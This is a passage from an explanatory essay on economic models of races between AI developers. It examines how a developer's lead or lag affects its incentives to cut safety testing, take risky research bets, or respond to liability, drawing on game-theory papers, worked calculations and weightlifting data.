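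The prize also seems large enough to support more than one company, since Anthropic and OpenAI both take in billions of dollars a quarter. But a laggard with high revenue can still lose money, and then it can stay in the race only while investors are willing to fund it.

Companies keep their unreleased models private, so rivals see only part of their progress. A laggard can therefore catch up before the leader knows, as in the hidden-progress model.

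AI developers often overtake one another. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven weeks at the top* reports that the top place on Epoch AI's capabilities index has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in early 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. In some of these changes, a company overtook its own earlier model. Globaia, which charts the same index, counts 12 changes between companies since GPT-4's release, or roughly one every three months if GPT-4's year at the top is left out.

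Some of these changes may be noise, because small differences in the index mean little. The index also covers only released models, so one company could have had a longer lead in private. Even so, the record is hard to reconcile with the idea that a small lead makes rivals quit. Several companies lost first place and later regained it, and a lead of seven weeks is probably too short for a rival to build a new model in response.

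Laggards also catch up quickly, though estimates of the lag vary. According to SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, open-weight models first matched GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, more than a year after its release, and GPT-4o that December, about seven months after its release. Epoch AI once put the average lag at three months, and its figure for 2026 is four. But *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune models to public tests, so the longer estimate may be more accurate.

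These figures do not show how much of the catching up is copying and how much is the laggards' own research. The difference matters because copying can keep a laggard in the race but can also reduce effort. In Doraszelski's model, when the loser can imitate the winner immediately and for free, each firm would rather wait for the other to pay for the discovery, and both do too little research. AI companies don't seem to be at that extreme, because even a four-month lag gives the leader time to sell something its followers can't match. Copying may also get harder. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training models directly on feedback from their users, which a follower without those users would lack.

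A small lead clearly does not end the race between AI developers, but it is harder to tell whether they work hardest when level. In Rasmusen's model, frequent leapfrogging flattens the peak in effort that occurs when rivals are level, and Hörner's endless race need not have such a peak. In Doraszelski's model, laggards outwork leaders only because a leader's knowledge can replace new research. Doraszelski acknowledges that leaders would have more reason to keep working if knowledge were useful only in combination with new research. That may describe AI better, because a company that stops training new models soon loses its lead, while a good model can help its developer build the next one.

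## What cutting safety gains and costs at each position

A developer can compete harder without cutting safety, for example by hiring more researchers or renting more chips while still testing its models as thoroughly as before. Competition gives it a reason to cut safety work only if that work slows it down and customers don't reward it for doing the work.

### When racing harder leaves safety work alone

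*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that divide their computing power between performance and safety. In the model, θ is how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves. It can be low or even negative when customers want only safe products. For example, few people would buy a self-driving car that often crashes, so its maker gains little by neglecting safety. When θ is low, developers keep safety high even if they are level, but when it is high, helping a weaker developer draw level leads both to cut safety.

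Competition can increase spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) considers firms that build products on the same AI model, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give bad legal advice. Each firm pays for its own accidents through penalties or a damaged reputation. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals, so each firm invests more in safety than would maximise their joint profit. If two firms sell fairly close substitutes (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1) and doubling the safety data halves the accident rate, Tsoy's formulas imply that the firms use about 29% more safety data than would maximise joint profit. With more firms, though, each sells less and has less reason to invest.

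The AI model's supplier may still invest too little in safety, because it cannot charge the firms for the full benefit. Frontier developers are often in this supplier's position. Tsoy's main model has only one supplier and leaves out catastrophes, so it gives little reassurance about a race between developers. Customers are also a weak check on harms that fall on other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

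Safety work is also protected if it uses no staff, chips or time that could speed up development. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety research advances at its own pace however fast the firms develop AI.

### A simple calculation

Suppose two developers are racing and one is deciding whether to skip a week of testing. As an illustration, let its chance of winning be

*p* = 1/(1 + exp(−gap/*w*)),

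where the gap is its lead in weeks (negative if it is behind) and *w* measures how much luck matters. Each week it saves raises *p* by about *p*(1 − *p*)/*w*. The product *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 when the developers are level, 0.20 when the gap is *w* and 0.10 when the gap is 2*w*, whether the developer is ahead or behind.

If *w* is ten weeks, skipping a week adds about 2.5 percentage points to a level developer's chance of winning, but only about 1 point if the gap is twenty weeks. The developer must weigh this gain against the added chance of an accident. The table assumes that the developer's loss from an accident would equal the value of the prize, and shows the largest added accident risk, in percentage points, that it would accept to save one week.

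| Position | Chance of winning | If it pays for an accident win or lose | If it pays only when it wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 weeks behind | 12% | 1.0 | 8.8 |
| 10 weeks behind | 27% | 2.0 | 7.3 |
| Level | 50% | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 10 weeks ahead | 73% | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 20 weeks ahead | 88% | 1.0 | 1.2 |

If an accident harms the developer whether it wins or loses, the expected harm is the same at every position, so the temptation to cut safety is greatest when rivals are level. If an accident harms it only when it wins, the expected harm is proportional to its chance of winning, *p*. Dividing the gain from cutting safety, *p*(1 − *p*), by *p* leaves 1 − *p*, which is 0.50 for a level developer, 0.73 and 0.88 for the laggard, and 0.27 and 0.12 for the leader. The laggard is then the most tempted because, although skipping a week of safety work hardly improves its chance of winning, it will probably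 lose and so avoid the harm.

The less luck there is, the more safety cutting is concentrated among level rivals. If *w* is five weeks instead of ten and developers bear the harm whether they win or lose, a level developer would accept 5 points of added risk to save a week, but one that is twenty weeks ahead or behind would accept only about 0.35.

In this calculation, the prize, the rival's safety and the danger of each skipped week are fixed, and losing safely is worth nothing wherever the developer started. If both developers skip a week, both take on extra risk and the gap between them does not change.

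It also leaves out what a developer can learn by waiting. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms whose technologies may share the same flaws. The first to launch gains a larger share of the market, but its rival learns from the launch whether the technology is safe. If the flaws are identical and private tests reveal little, each firm may hold back in the hope that the other goes first, but if private tests are informative, both may launch too early.

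### When a developer pays for an accident

A shared risk can harm a developer whether it wins or loses, or only if it wins. The same is true of a private risk.

In *To regulate or not* (2019), a developer that ignores safety risks a private accident, a setback that wipes out its own gains from the race but not its rivals'. A laggard that expects to gain little therefore has little to lose from one. But if a product already on sale injures someone, its maker may have to pay compensation whether or not it goes on to win the race. This cost is also private, and it restrains a laggard as much as a leader.

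Jensen and colleagues compare two assumptions about shared disasters. If any developer's system can cause the disaster, a laggard's carelessness can hurt the laggard even if it loses the race, so the temptation to cut safety peaks when rivals are level. If only the winner's system can cause it, a laggard's carelessness matters only if the laggard wins, which is unlikely. The laggard still suffers if the leader's system causes a disaster, but its own safety work would not have prevented that disaster. Some of their results about which developer to subsidise depend on which assumption they use.

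Many accidents probably fall in between. For example, a disaster that destroyed the whole AI industry would wipe out both developers' ordinary business and the winner's prize. If the prize is worth three times as much as a developer's business, the temptation to cut safety is strongest for a developer with a one-in-three chance of winning. If *w* is ten weeks, that developer is about seven weeks behind. It would accept 3.3 points of added risk to save a week, only slightly more than the 3.0 points a level developer would accept.

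The table also suggests that liability would restrain laggards far more than leaders. If developers had to pay whether they won or lost, rather than only when they won, the added risk that a developer twenty weeks behind would accept would fall from 8.8 points to 1.0. For one twenty weeks ahead, it would fall only from 1.2 to 1.0. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly finds that well-designed private liability can deter unsafe deployment, even when firms would otherwise race towards a shared catastrophe at an expected loss. However, liability does little to deter a laggard that could not afford to pay.

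### The number of rivals is not the gap

The gap between level developers is zero whether there are two of them or five. If another developer enters the race two years behind, the number of rivals rises but the gap between the leader and the next rival stays the same.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study how the number of firms affects a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match or outdo people at a wide range of mental tasks. In their model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of building AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of disaster but delays arrival. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of the pool into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous when it does.

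They also find that firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the market is below a critical size. In larger markets, firms expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good, but they race anyway. Dziuda explained in an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

Suppose winning safely is worth 10, a disaster is worth −100 to every firm, and the winner's system has a 20% chance of causing one. Winning is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 on average, so every firm would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that quits alone can expect −20, because a rival will still win, with the same 20% chance of disaster.

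Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the risk of doom depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. With few firms, extra resources may make AGI safer, because each firm can do more safety work while also moving faster. Restricting computing power could therefore raise the risk of doom in a small market.

One of the three had reached the opposite conclusion about the number of rivals a year earlier, in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025). In that paper's model, looser restraints make a player's technology stronger, and the least careful player sets the risk of catastrophe for everyone. Two players are the worst case as long as the value of the prize is no greater than the harm from a catastrophe. This is because a slightly stronger technology is less likely to decide who wins when there are more players.

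Suppose the loss from a catastrophe is ten times the value of the prize, and a 5% advantage is enough to beat a single rival 81% of the time. Polborn's formula then puts the chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium at 42% with two players, 39% with three and 21% with ten.

The calculation above can produce either result. Each of *N* level developers has a chance *p* = 1/*N* of winning, so going from two developers to four lowers *p*(1 − *p*) from 0.25 to 0.19 but raises 1 − *p* from 0.50 to 0.75. More rivals therefore reduce the temptation to cut safety if developers bear the harm from accidents whether they win or lose, as in Polborn's model, and increase it if they bear the harm only when they win. This may explain only part of the disagreement, because adding firms in the later paper also leaves each with a smaller share of the resources.

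### How much of the hurry comes from the contest

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* estimates how strongly different forces push level developers to hurry. It models three identical companies during the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to spend on capability research. Safety research always gets 5%, so extra capability research takes computing power from customers. No company cuts safety work, but going faster leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up. A catastrophe at any company destroys what all three stand to gain.

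A company accepts another month of delay only if this reduces the total danger by enough. The paper calls the required reduction a hurdle. For *N* racing companies, it is

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month. Of this, 0.25 points come from impatience and 0.5 from the fact that each company bears only part of the danger its speed adds. The other 7.5 come from the contest for the prize. Under a common rule that sets one research share for all three, speed no longer affects who wins and the companies count the full danger, so the hurdle is just 0.25%.

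| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but speed does not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first closes 91% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule. If each company first had to count all the danger it adds, that alone would lower the risk to 33%, and removing the contest would then close only 39% of the original difference. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the two effects multiply, so a company that counts only a third of the danger it adds responds three times as strongly to any gain from speed. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's average share falls to 44%.

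The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the paper sets κ so that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, so these figures are not forecasts. The result shows that impatience and shared danger alone could not explain such a fast race, but it doesn't establish that real companies care this much about the prize.

In this model, one company's restraint achieves far less than a common rule. If one company cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that rivals slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution. More research also partly offsets extra safety work. If all three companies raise their safety share from 5% to 25%, they also raise their research share to 75%, and the risk falls only to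 about 54%.

Here too, the race is riskier with more companies. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two and 81% with four, assuming that each company causes a smaller part of the danger as their number grows. If the danger from each company stays fixed instead, the contest adds most to the hurdle when there are three companies, although the total risk still rises with their number.

The paper's three companies are identical, so none leads or lags. But the paper uses the same kind of formula for the chance of winning as the simple calculation above, and its κ corresponds to a *w* of about 13 months. With that much luck, a four-month gap, like the one Epoch AI measured between open-weight and closed models, lowers *p*(1 − *p*) only from 0.25 to 0.244. Developers that bear the consequences of accidents whether they win or lose would then be almost as tempted to cut safety as if they were level.

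## Why level rivals may cut most

Armstrong and colleagues model a race without luck, so even a tiny advantage decides who wins. In their model, rivals who are exactly level and know each other's capabilities take no safety precautions.

### Undercutting a rival on safety

The team with the highest score, capability minus safety (*c* − *s*), wins the race. Safety runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety), and the winner's safety level is also the probability that its system causes no disaster. A team values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, and a disaster at 0. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* gives a complete ban on the technology as an example of a disaster that would hit every firm equally.

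The gap is in the same units as safety, so if complete safety took a year longer than no precautions, a gap of 0.1 would be a lead of about five weeks.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader has chosen safety *s*. To win, the laggard must choose a safety level just below *s* − gap, which is then also its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). It therefore undercuts the leader whenever

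*s* − gap > *s*(1 − *e*), or equivalently *s* > gap/*e*.

The leader chooses the most safety it can have without giving the laggard a reason to undercut it, which is *s* = gap/*e*, or complete safety if the gap is at least *e*. The table shows the results for an enmity of 0.5. The laggard's safety comes from *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which contains this model as a special case.

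| Gap | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% |

The laggard takes fewer precautions than the leader, but this adds no risk because the laggard always loses. All the risk comes from the leader cutting safety to stay ahead of a close rival.

Level teams cut safety to zero much as two shops in a price war keep undercutting each other. If both began with complete safety and an even chance of winning, and winning was worth 1 and losing 0.5, each would have an expected payoff of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. But a team that cut safety very slightly would be certain to win, raising its expected payoff to almost 1. Its rival would then cut slightly more, and so on until neither took any precautions and both had an expected payoff of zero.

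Lower enmity shrinks the range of gaps in which the leader cuts safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* implies that enmity would in effect halve if the winner promised half its profits to causes that every team valued as much as its own success. A leader with a gap of 0.1 would then choose a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.2.

A worse disaster has a similar effect. Suppose a safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win 0 and a disaster −9. Rescaling so that a disaster is worth 0 and a safe win 1 gives an enmity of 0.1, so a gap of 0.1 is enough for complete safety. But if the gap is exactly zero, any enmity reduces safety to zero, however bad the disaster would be.

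### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability, and teams that don't know even that. A developer can be unsure of its own capability even when it knows exactly how many researchers and chips it has, because it may not know how hard transformative AI is to build.

Suppose two teams have full enmity (*e* = 1) and each is equally likely to have any capability between 0 and 1. If neither team knows either capability, both choose a safety of 0.5. If each knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety of half that number. If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals the gap between them. The table shows the winner's safety for three pairs of teams, and the risk averaged over all possible pairs.

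| Capabilities | Neither capability known | Own capability known | Both capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average chance of disaster | 50% | 67% | 67% |

When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones cut safety most, for the same reason that laggards do when they suffer from an accident only if they win. A team with a capability of 0.2 has only a 20% chance of facing a weaker rival, so its carelessness will probably not matter.

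When both capabilities are public, a strong team is careful against a weak rival but reckless against another strong one. The same developer might therefore cut safety because it is weak or because its rival is close, depending on what it knows. Real AI developers know only some of their rivals' capabilities, since they can test each other's released models but not unreleased ones.

The two 67% figures are equal only because of the numbers chosen. If capabilities range from 0 to 4, so that cutting safety matters less to who wins, the risk is 0% when teams know nothing, 8% when each knows only its own capability (private knowledge) and 23% when each knows both (public knowledge). Public knowledge is riskier here because a disaster only requires the teams to be close in capability, whereas with private knowledge both must be weak. Low enmity can reverse this order. With an enmity of 0.5 and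 capabilities from 0 to 0.5, the risk is 78% with private knowledge and 67% with public knowledge. *Information Hazards* finds that luck can also reverse the order.

### When a shared catastrophe does not deter

It seems natural that a large enough catastrophe would make both rivals stop. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first posted in December 2025, argues that it would not. In its model, two equal players can each deploy artificial general intelligence, and whoever deploys first takes the whole prize, *V*. The system is safe with probability π. If it isn't, both players lose *D*. Deploying costs *I*. The expected payoffs are:

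- Deploying first: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Letting the rival deploy first: −(1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same whichever player deploys first, so it drops out of the comparison. A player prefers to go first whenever π*V* > *I*, no matter how large *D* is. But it expects to gain from deploying only if π*V* > *I* + (1 − π)*D*. The paper calls the range between these two conditions the "suicide region", because each player there would deploy at an expected loss to stop the other from deploying first.

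For example, suppose the prize is worth 100, the chance of safety is 80%, the cost of deploying is 10 and the loss from a catastrophe is 1,000. Deploying first is worth 80 − 200 − 10 = −130, and letting the rival go first is worth −200. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, the payoffs would be −1,930 and −2,000, so going first would still be better by 70.

The argument depends on the rival being about to deploy an equally dangerous system. If the rival would also wait, a player would get −130 from deploying and 0 from waiting, with the catastrophe counted in full, so two players that trusted each other to wait would both wait. *Strategic Preemption* assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will keep accelerating. It contrasts this with a model from RAND, an American research institute, in which players decide whether to race before they begin. In that model, cooperation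 can last if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first.

The argument therefore applies mainly to level rivals. A leader that knows its rival cannot deploy for a long time can wait without losing the prize. *Strategic Preemption* accepts that such a leader would deploy only once it expected to gain.

The catastrophe also matters again if one system is safer than the other. Suppose a player thinks its own system has an 85% chance of being safe and its rival's only 80%. If a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000, going first is better by 125 instead of 70, and a worse catastrophe would increase that advantage. By the same formula, a player that thought its own system was more dangerous than its rival's would have a reason to hold back, but few developers are likely to think that about themselves.

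*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* reaches a less bleak result because, in its model, every company's research adds to the danger, not just the winner's. Each company therefore takes into account the part of this added danger that it bears itself, and a large enough danger slows all of them.

*Strategic Preemption* proposes two ways to keep the players from deploying until their combined expected gain is positive. The first is to make a player that deploys an unsafe system liable for 2*D*, or 2,000 in the example. According to the paper, nobody could post that much collateral against global ruin, but smaller sums would still help. The second is to share the prize, but the rival would need about 49% of it in the example.

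### How luck changes the result

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the slightest advantage guarantees victory. *Information Hazards* adds luck through a number, *m*, which measures how decisive a difference in performance is. When *m* is infinite, there is no luck. For level teams that know each other's capabilities, its formulas give

*s* = 2/(*me*),

up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity, level teams choose a safety of 0.1 if *m* is 20, 0.5 if *m* is 4 and 1 if *m* is 2. The result that level teams abandon all precautions therefore doesn't survive even a moderate amount of luck. Nor is the size of a disaster irrelevant to level teams any more, since a worse disaster means lower enmity and so more safety.

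Level races remain the most dangerous, but level teams may no longer cut safety the most. With full enmity and *m* = 4, level teams each choose a safety of 0.5. When the gap is 0.5, the leader chooses 0.72 and the laggard 0.38, so the laggard cuts more than a level team would. The chance of disaster still falls from 50% to about 40%, because the leader is more careful and wins 65% of the time.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also includes luck, but limits two rival states to two choices. Each can pause, which is completely safe, or race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. The table applies the paper's formulas to two states that each place no value on a rival's safe victory. It shows the harm of a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe win. At a gap of 0.2, the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice.

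| Cost of catastrophe | Level | Gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 1.5 | Both race | Only the laggard races |
| 5 | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

When the cost of catastrophe is 1.5, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. When the cost is 5, level states can be stuck in a race that both would rather avoid, since neither wants to be the only one to pause. Here the cost of catastrophe does affect level rivals, because a state that pauses makes the world safer if it wins.

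Armstrong and colleagues' model already lets a catastrophe be worse than losing when enmity is below 1, as the rescaling above shows, although Roussel and colleagues present this as an advance of their own model. The new outcomes must therefore come from luck and the all-or-nothing choice between a full pause and a full race. Real developers have many options in between, so the sharp boundaries in the table are probably artificial.

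### When safety costs less speed

Subtracting *s* from *c* means that each unit of safety lowers performance by one unit. If it lowered performance by *k* units, the leader in the model without luck would choose *s* = gap/(*ke*). Halving *k* would therefore double the leader's safety at any given lead. With an enmity of 0.5 and a gap of 0.1, reducing *k* from 1 to 0.5 would raise safety from 0.2 to 0.4. Exactly level teams would still choose zero safety, because any time saved would still decide the race.

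The model also seems unrealistic in assuming that each increase in safety slows a team equally, since some precautions take hardly any time and others take months. Suppose a team could reach a safety of 0.8 without slowing down, and only the last fifth slowed it. No team would gain by dropping below 0.8, even if its rival were exactly level. The model's prediction is therefore best read as level teams dropping whatever safety work slows them down, which may be much less than all of it.

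### When losers also bear a cost

Since only the winner's system can cause a disaster, the laggard loses nothing by taking few precautions. Its lack of caution puts pressure on the leader, which could take more care if the laggard did.

*Information Hazards* relaxes this assumption by letting the loser's safety count too. It finds that level teams that know no one's capability then cut safety more, because each bears the full disadvantage of its own precautions while its rival shares the benefit. The same happens when capabilities are public. If both teams' precautions count equally, with full enmity and *m* = 4, level teams choose a safety of 0.25 instead of 0.5.

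Being level is then no worse than being slightly apart. With a gap of 0.25, the formulas give the leader a safety of 0.375 and the laggard 0.125, which still averages 0.25. The average does not rise until the gap exceeds 0.5. The leader takes more care as it pulls ahead, but the laggard takes advantage by taking less. The claim that level races are the most dangerous is therefore weaker if a losing developer's system can also do great harm.

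A penalty that losers also had to pay would help level teams more. Suppose a team that took no precautions had to pay half the value of the prize, win or lose, and teams that cut safety less paid proportionally less. Even if it were sure to win, a team with a safety of one third would only break even, because it would expect to gain 1/3 of the prize's value and pay 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 in penalties. Any lower safety would bring an expected net loss, which a team could avoid by being completely safe, so even exactly level teams would never go below one third.

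### When developers can respond and learn

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their level of safety once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change speed at any time and observe each other, so a firm can hold back on the understanding that its rival will too. In the equilibrium with pacing, level firms pause unless their capabilities are already too far beyond what safety research can handle, in which case they race.

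Whether level firms gain from pacing depends on how much growth they would give up. Suppose each firm's profits would grow by 4% a year if both raced, and safety research advances at half the speed of racing firms. Pacing themselves to safety research would then limit the firms' growth to 2%. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, both would be better off pacing from the outset if the risk of disaster from racing were equivalent to a constant risk above 2% a year.

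Even then, each might race because it expects the other to, or because it gains more by advancing alone than if both advance. Pacing is also harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that breaks the understanding can build a larger lead before its rival responds. But level rivals that can watch each other need not cut safety at all, an outcome that is impossible in the one-off model without luck.

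Repeated decisions matter most if developers learn something while they wait. If the companies in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* learned nothing from safety research, delay would only prolong their exposure to dangerous systems, so they would not slow down, whether they were racing or under a common rule.

Developers can also learn from a rival's launch, which is why firms in Choi and colleagues' model sometimes wait for each other. But a race to the bottom becomes more likely as the firms' technologies become more alike. A firm that launches first with a system much like its rival's takes a risk that the rival would otherwise have taken, and gets the larger market share.

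## Why laggards choose riskier bets

In the models so far, cutting safety gains a developer a predictable amount of speed or performance. But many real projects have uncertain results, and a developer that is behind may care less about a project's average result than about its best possible one. Economists call this a choice of variance, a measure of how widely the possible results are spread.

### The same average, a wider spread

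In a hypothetical race with one round left, each competitor picks one of two projects. The narrow project always advances it three steps. The wide project also advances it three steps on average, but with a 25% chance of six steps, a 50% chance of three and a 25% chance of none. The table shows how often a laggard starting two steps behind would win.

| | Leader picks narrow | Leader picks wide |
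|---|---|---|
| Laggard picks narrow | 0% | 25% |
| Laggard picks wide | 25% | 31% |

The laggard does better with the wide project and the leader does better with the narrow one, whatever the other chooses. If both choose accordingly, the laggard wins a quarter of the time, whereas it could never win if both chose the narrow project.

The laggard would pick the wide project even if it were worse on average. If that project's middle result were zero steps instead of three, its average would halve, but the laggard would still have a 25% chance of beating a leader that played safe. A laggard four steps behind a leader that plays safe can't win with either project, so it has no reason to gamble.

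Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance*, gives conditions under which the leader picks the safe technology and the laggard the risky one in a race with no last round. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* finds that a follower is more likely to choose the riskier of two research paths that require the same effort on average. Tsetlin, Gaba and Winkler (2004), in *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps*, advise contestants to maximise variability when they are in a weak position and minimise it when they are in a strong one.

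A laggard can also gamble by working on something different from the leader. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) describes two laboratories choosing between two research paths, such as two ceramics that might make a better superconductor. If both try the same ceramic, they succeed or fail together and the gap between them stays the same. If they try different ones, each with an even chance of working, the gap has a one-in-four chance of shrinking and a one-in-four chance of growing. The laggard therefore wants to try a different ceramic from the leader, while the leader wants both to try the same one.

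When one path is slightly more promising, the leader takes it more often and the laggard less often, so on average the leader pulls further ahead. When one path is much better, both take it. Cabral compares this to sailing, where a leading boat covers its only rival by following the same course. With more than two boats the best strategy is much more complicated, and Cabral suspects the same of research races. Several AI companies are close to the front, so their best strategies may be more complicated too.

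### When level rivals gamble too

*Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (Cabral and Anderson, 2004) models two firms whose choices affect how much the gap between them fluctuates but not which way it tends to move. In the model, patient firms play safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when they are far enough behind. Under a further condition, both firms take risks when neither is far ahead, including the one with a small lead, and one of them soon becomes dominant.

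Two level firms can both want to gamble. Suppose a leader earns 10 a month, a laggard earns nothing, and level firms earn 1 each because they are in a price war. A gamble that puts one firm ahead and the other behind, with even chances, would earn each an average of 5 a month, so both want it. If level firms earned 6 each, the same gamble would cost each of them 1 a month on average, and both would play safe. Both can gain only if a leader and a laggard together earn more than two level firms do.

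In the step-by-step model of innovation, that is true at every degree of competition except perfect collusion. The escape-competition effect can therefore make level firms take more risk as well as work harder.

Barilla and Gonçalves (2023), in *The Dynamics of Instability*, study the opposite case, in which the two players' combined income before costs is fixed, as when two countries dispute a territory. Either player can pay to make the situation more volatile, but since one's gain is the other's loss, they never both want volatility. Neither gambles when the shares are fairly even. When they are uneven, only the player with the smaller share gambles, and it gambles more as its share shrinks, because it can't end up with less than nothing.

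Two level AI developers may compete so hard on price that neither earns much, which gives both a reason to gamble on pulling ahead. But if the market is growing fast enough for both to do well, they have more to lose by gambling.

### How long a laggard keeps gambling

Some laggards give up instead of gambling, as in the races where a small lead makes a rival quit. *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) models both choices. Two competitors pay a running cost until one makes a discovery, which only the one in front can do. Each can choose a safe approach with steady progress or a risky one with variable progress, and either can quit for good.

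The laggard always takes the risky approach while it stays in the race, even if that approach is poor on average. If it took the safe approach, the leader could do the same and the gap would never close, so the laggard would be spending money on a race it would lose. When the risky approach is worse, the laggard quits sooner, but it doesn't switch to the safe one.

Suppose the leader needs two years on average to make the discovery, and both competitors discount the future at 5% a year. The risky approach is as fast as the safe one on average, but in about a third of cases, a year of using it brings either less than six months' progress or more than eighteen. If the prize is worth six years of running costs, Liu's equations imply that the laggard gambles until it is about seven months behind and then quits. If the prize is worth twenty years of running costs, it quits when it is about thirteen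 months behind.

The leader never uses the risky approach if it is no faster on average than the safe one. If it is up to about 15% faster, in the example with the smaller prize, the leader uses the safe approach while its lead is small but switches to the risky one when the laggard is close to quitting. One lucky step could then end the contest, and an unlucky one probably wouldn't let the laggard catch up. If the risky approach is faster still, both competitors always use it.

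### A bolder idea is not always a less safe one

In these models, a failed gamble leaves the gambler further behind and harms nobody else. A developer that bets on an untried way of training AI systems takes this kind of risk. If the method doesn't work, the developer has wasted money and time but hasn't necessarily built anything dangerous.

A laggard far behind needs a chance of a large gain, but skipping tests offers a likely small gain with a small chance of a large loss. A developer that skips two weeks of testing will usually gain two weeks and will occasionally cause an accident. If it was twenty weeks behind, gaining two weeks still leaves it eighteen weeks behind. The theory therefore predicts bold research by laggards more clearly than it predicts careless testing.

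A bold project has a wide spread of possible commercial results, and it also brings a greater chance of an accident when it is hard to make safe. A new kind of system might behave in ways that existing tests miss, or a developer might get the full benefit of a breakthrough only by releasing it before anyone has studied it properly.

A leader that enlarges a proven design while cutting back on tests takes little commercial risk, but its system may still become more dangerous. Cutting tests also speeds up development on average, so it resembles the faster risky approach in Liu's model, which can tempt leaders as well as laggards.

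### Weightlifters and football teams

Sport offers some of the clearest evidence on how rank affects risk-taking, because the rules are fixed and everyone can see the score. In weightlifting, each athlete gets three attempts at each of two lifts and must announce the weight before each attempt. Only the heaviest successful attempt at each lift counts. Choosing a heavier weight is riskier because it could add more to the score but the attempt is more likely to fail.

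Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, used records of 3,763 weightlifters at the Olympics and the World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006. They compared the same athlete at different points in the same competition, so the results don't merely reflect stronger athletes ranking higher. The weights athletes announced show what they meant to attempt. This makes announcements a better measure of risk-taking than results, since athletes near the top also failed more often at a given weight, perhaps because of the pressure.

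Athletes took more risk as their rank fell from first to sixth, then progressively less. From about eighteenth place down, they took no more risk than the leader. An athlete in sixth place announced at least 1.8 kg more than when in first, which is half the usual increase between attempts. This estimate accounts for the effect of earlier luck on rank. A simpler comparison gives about 0.9 kg. Each extra kilogram lowered the chance of success by about 1.2 percentage points, so even an extra 1.8 kg led to only about two more failures in every hundred attempts.

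The details also fit the theory. Two of the largest jumps in risk-taking were between first and second place and between third and fourth, where athletes drop out of the medals. Compared with athletes who had close rivals on both sides, those who were close behind the next competitor and well clear of the one below announced 1.2 kg more, while those who were far behind the next competitor and only just ahead of the one below announced 1.2 kg less.

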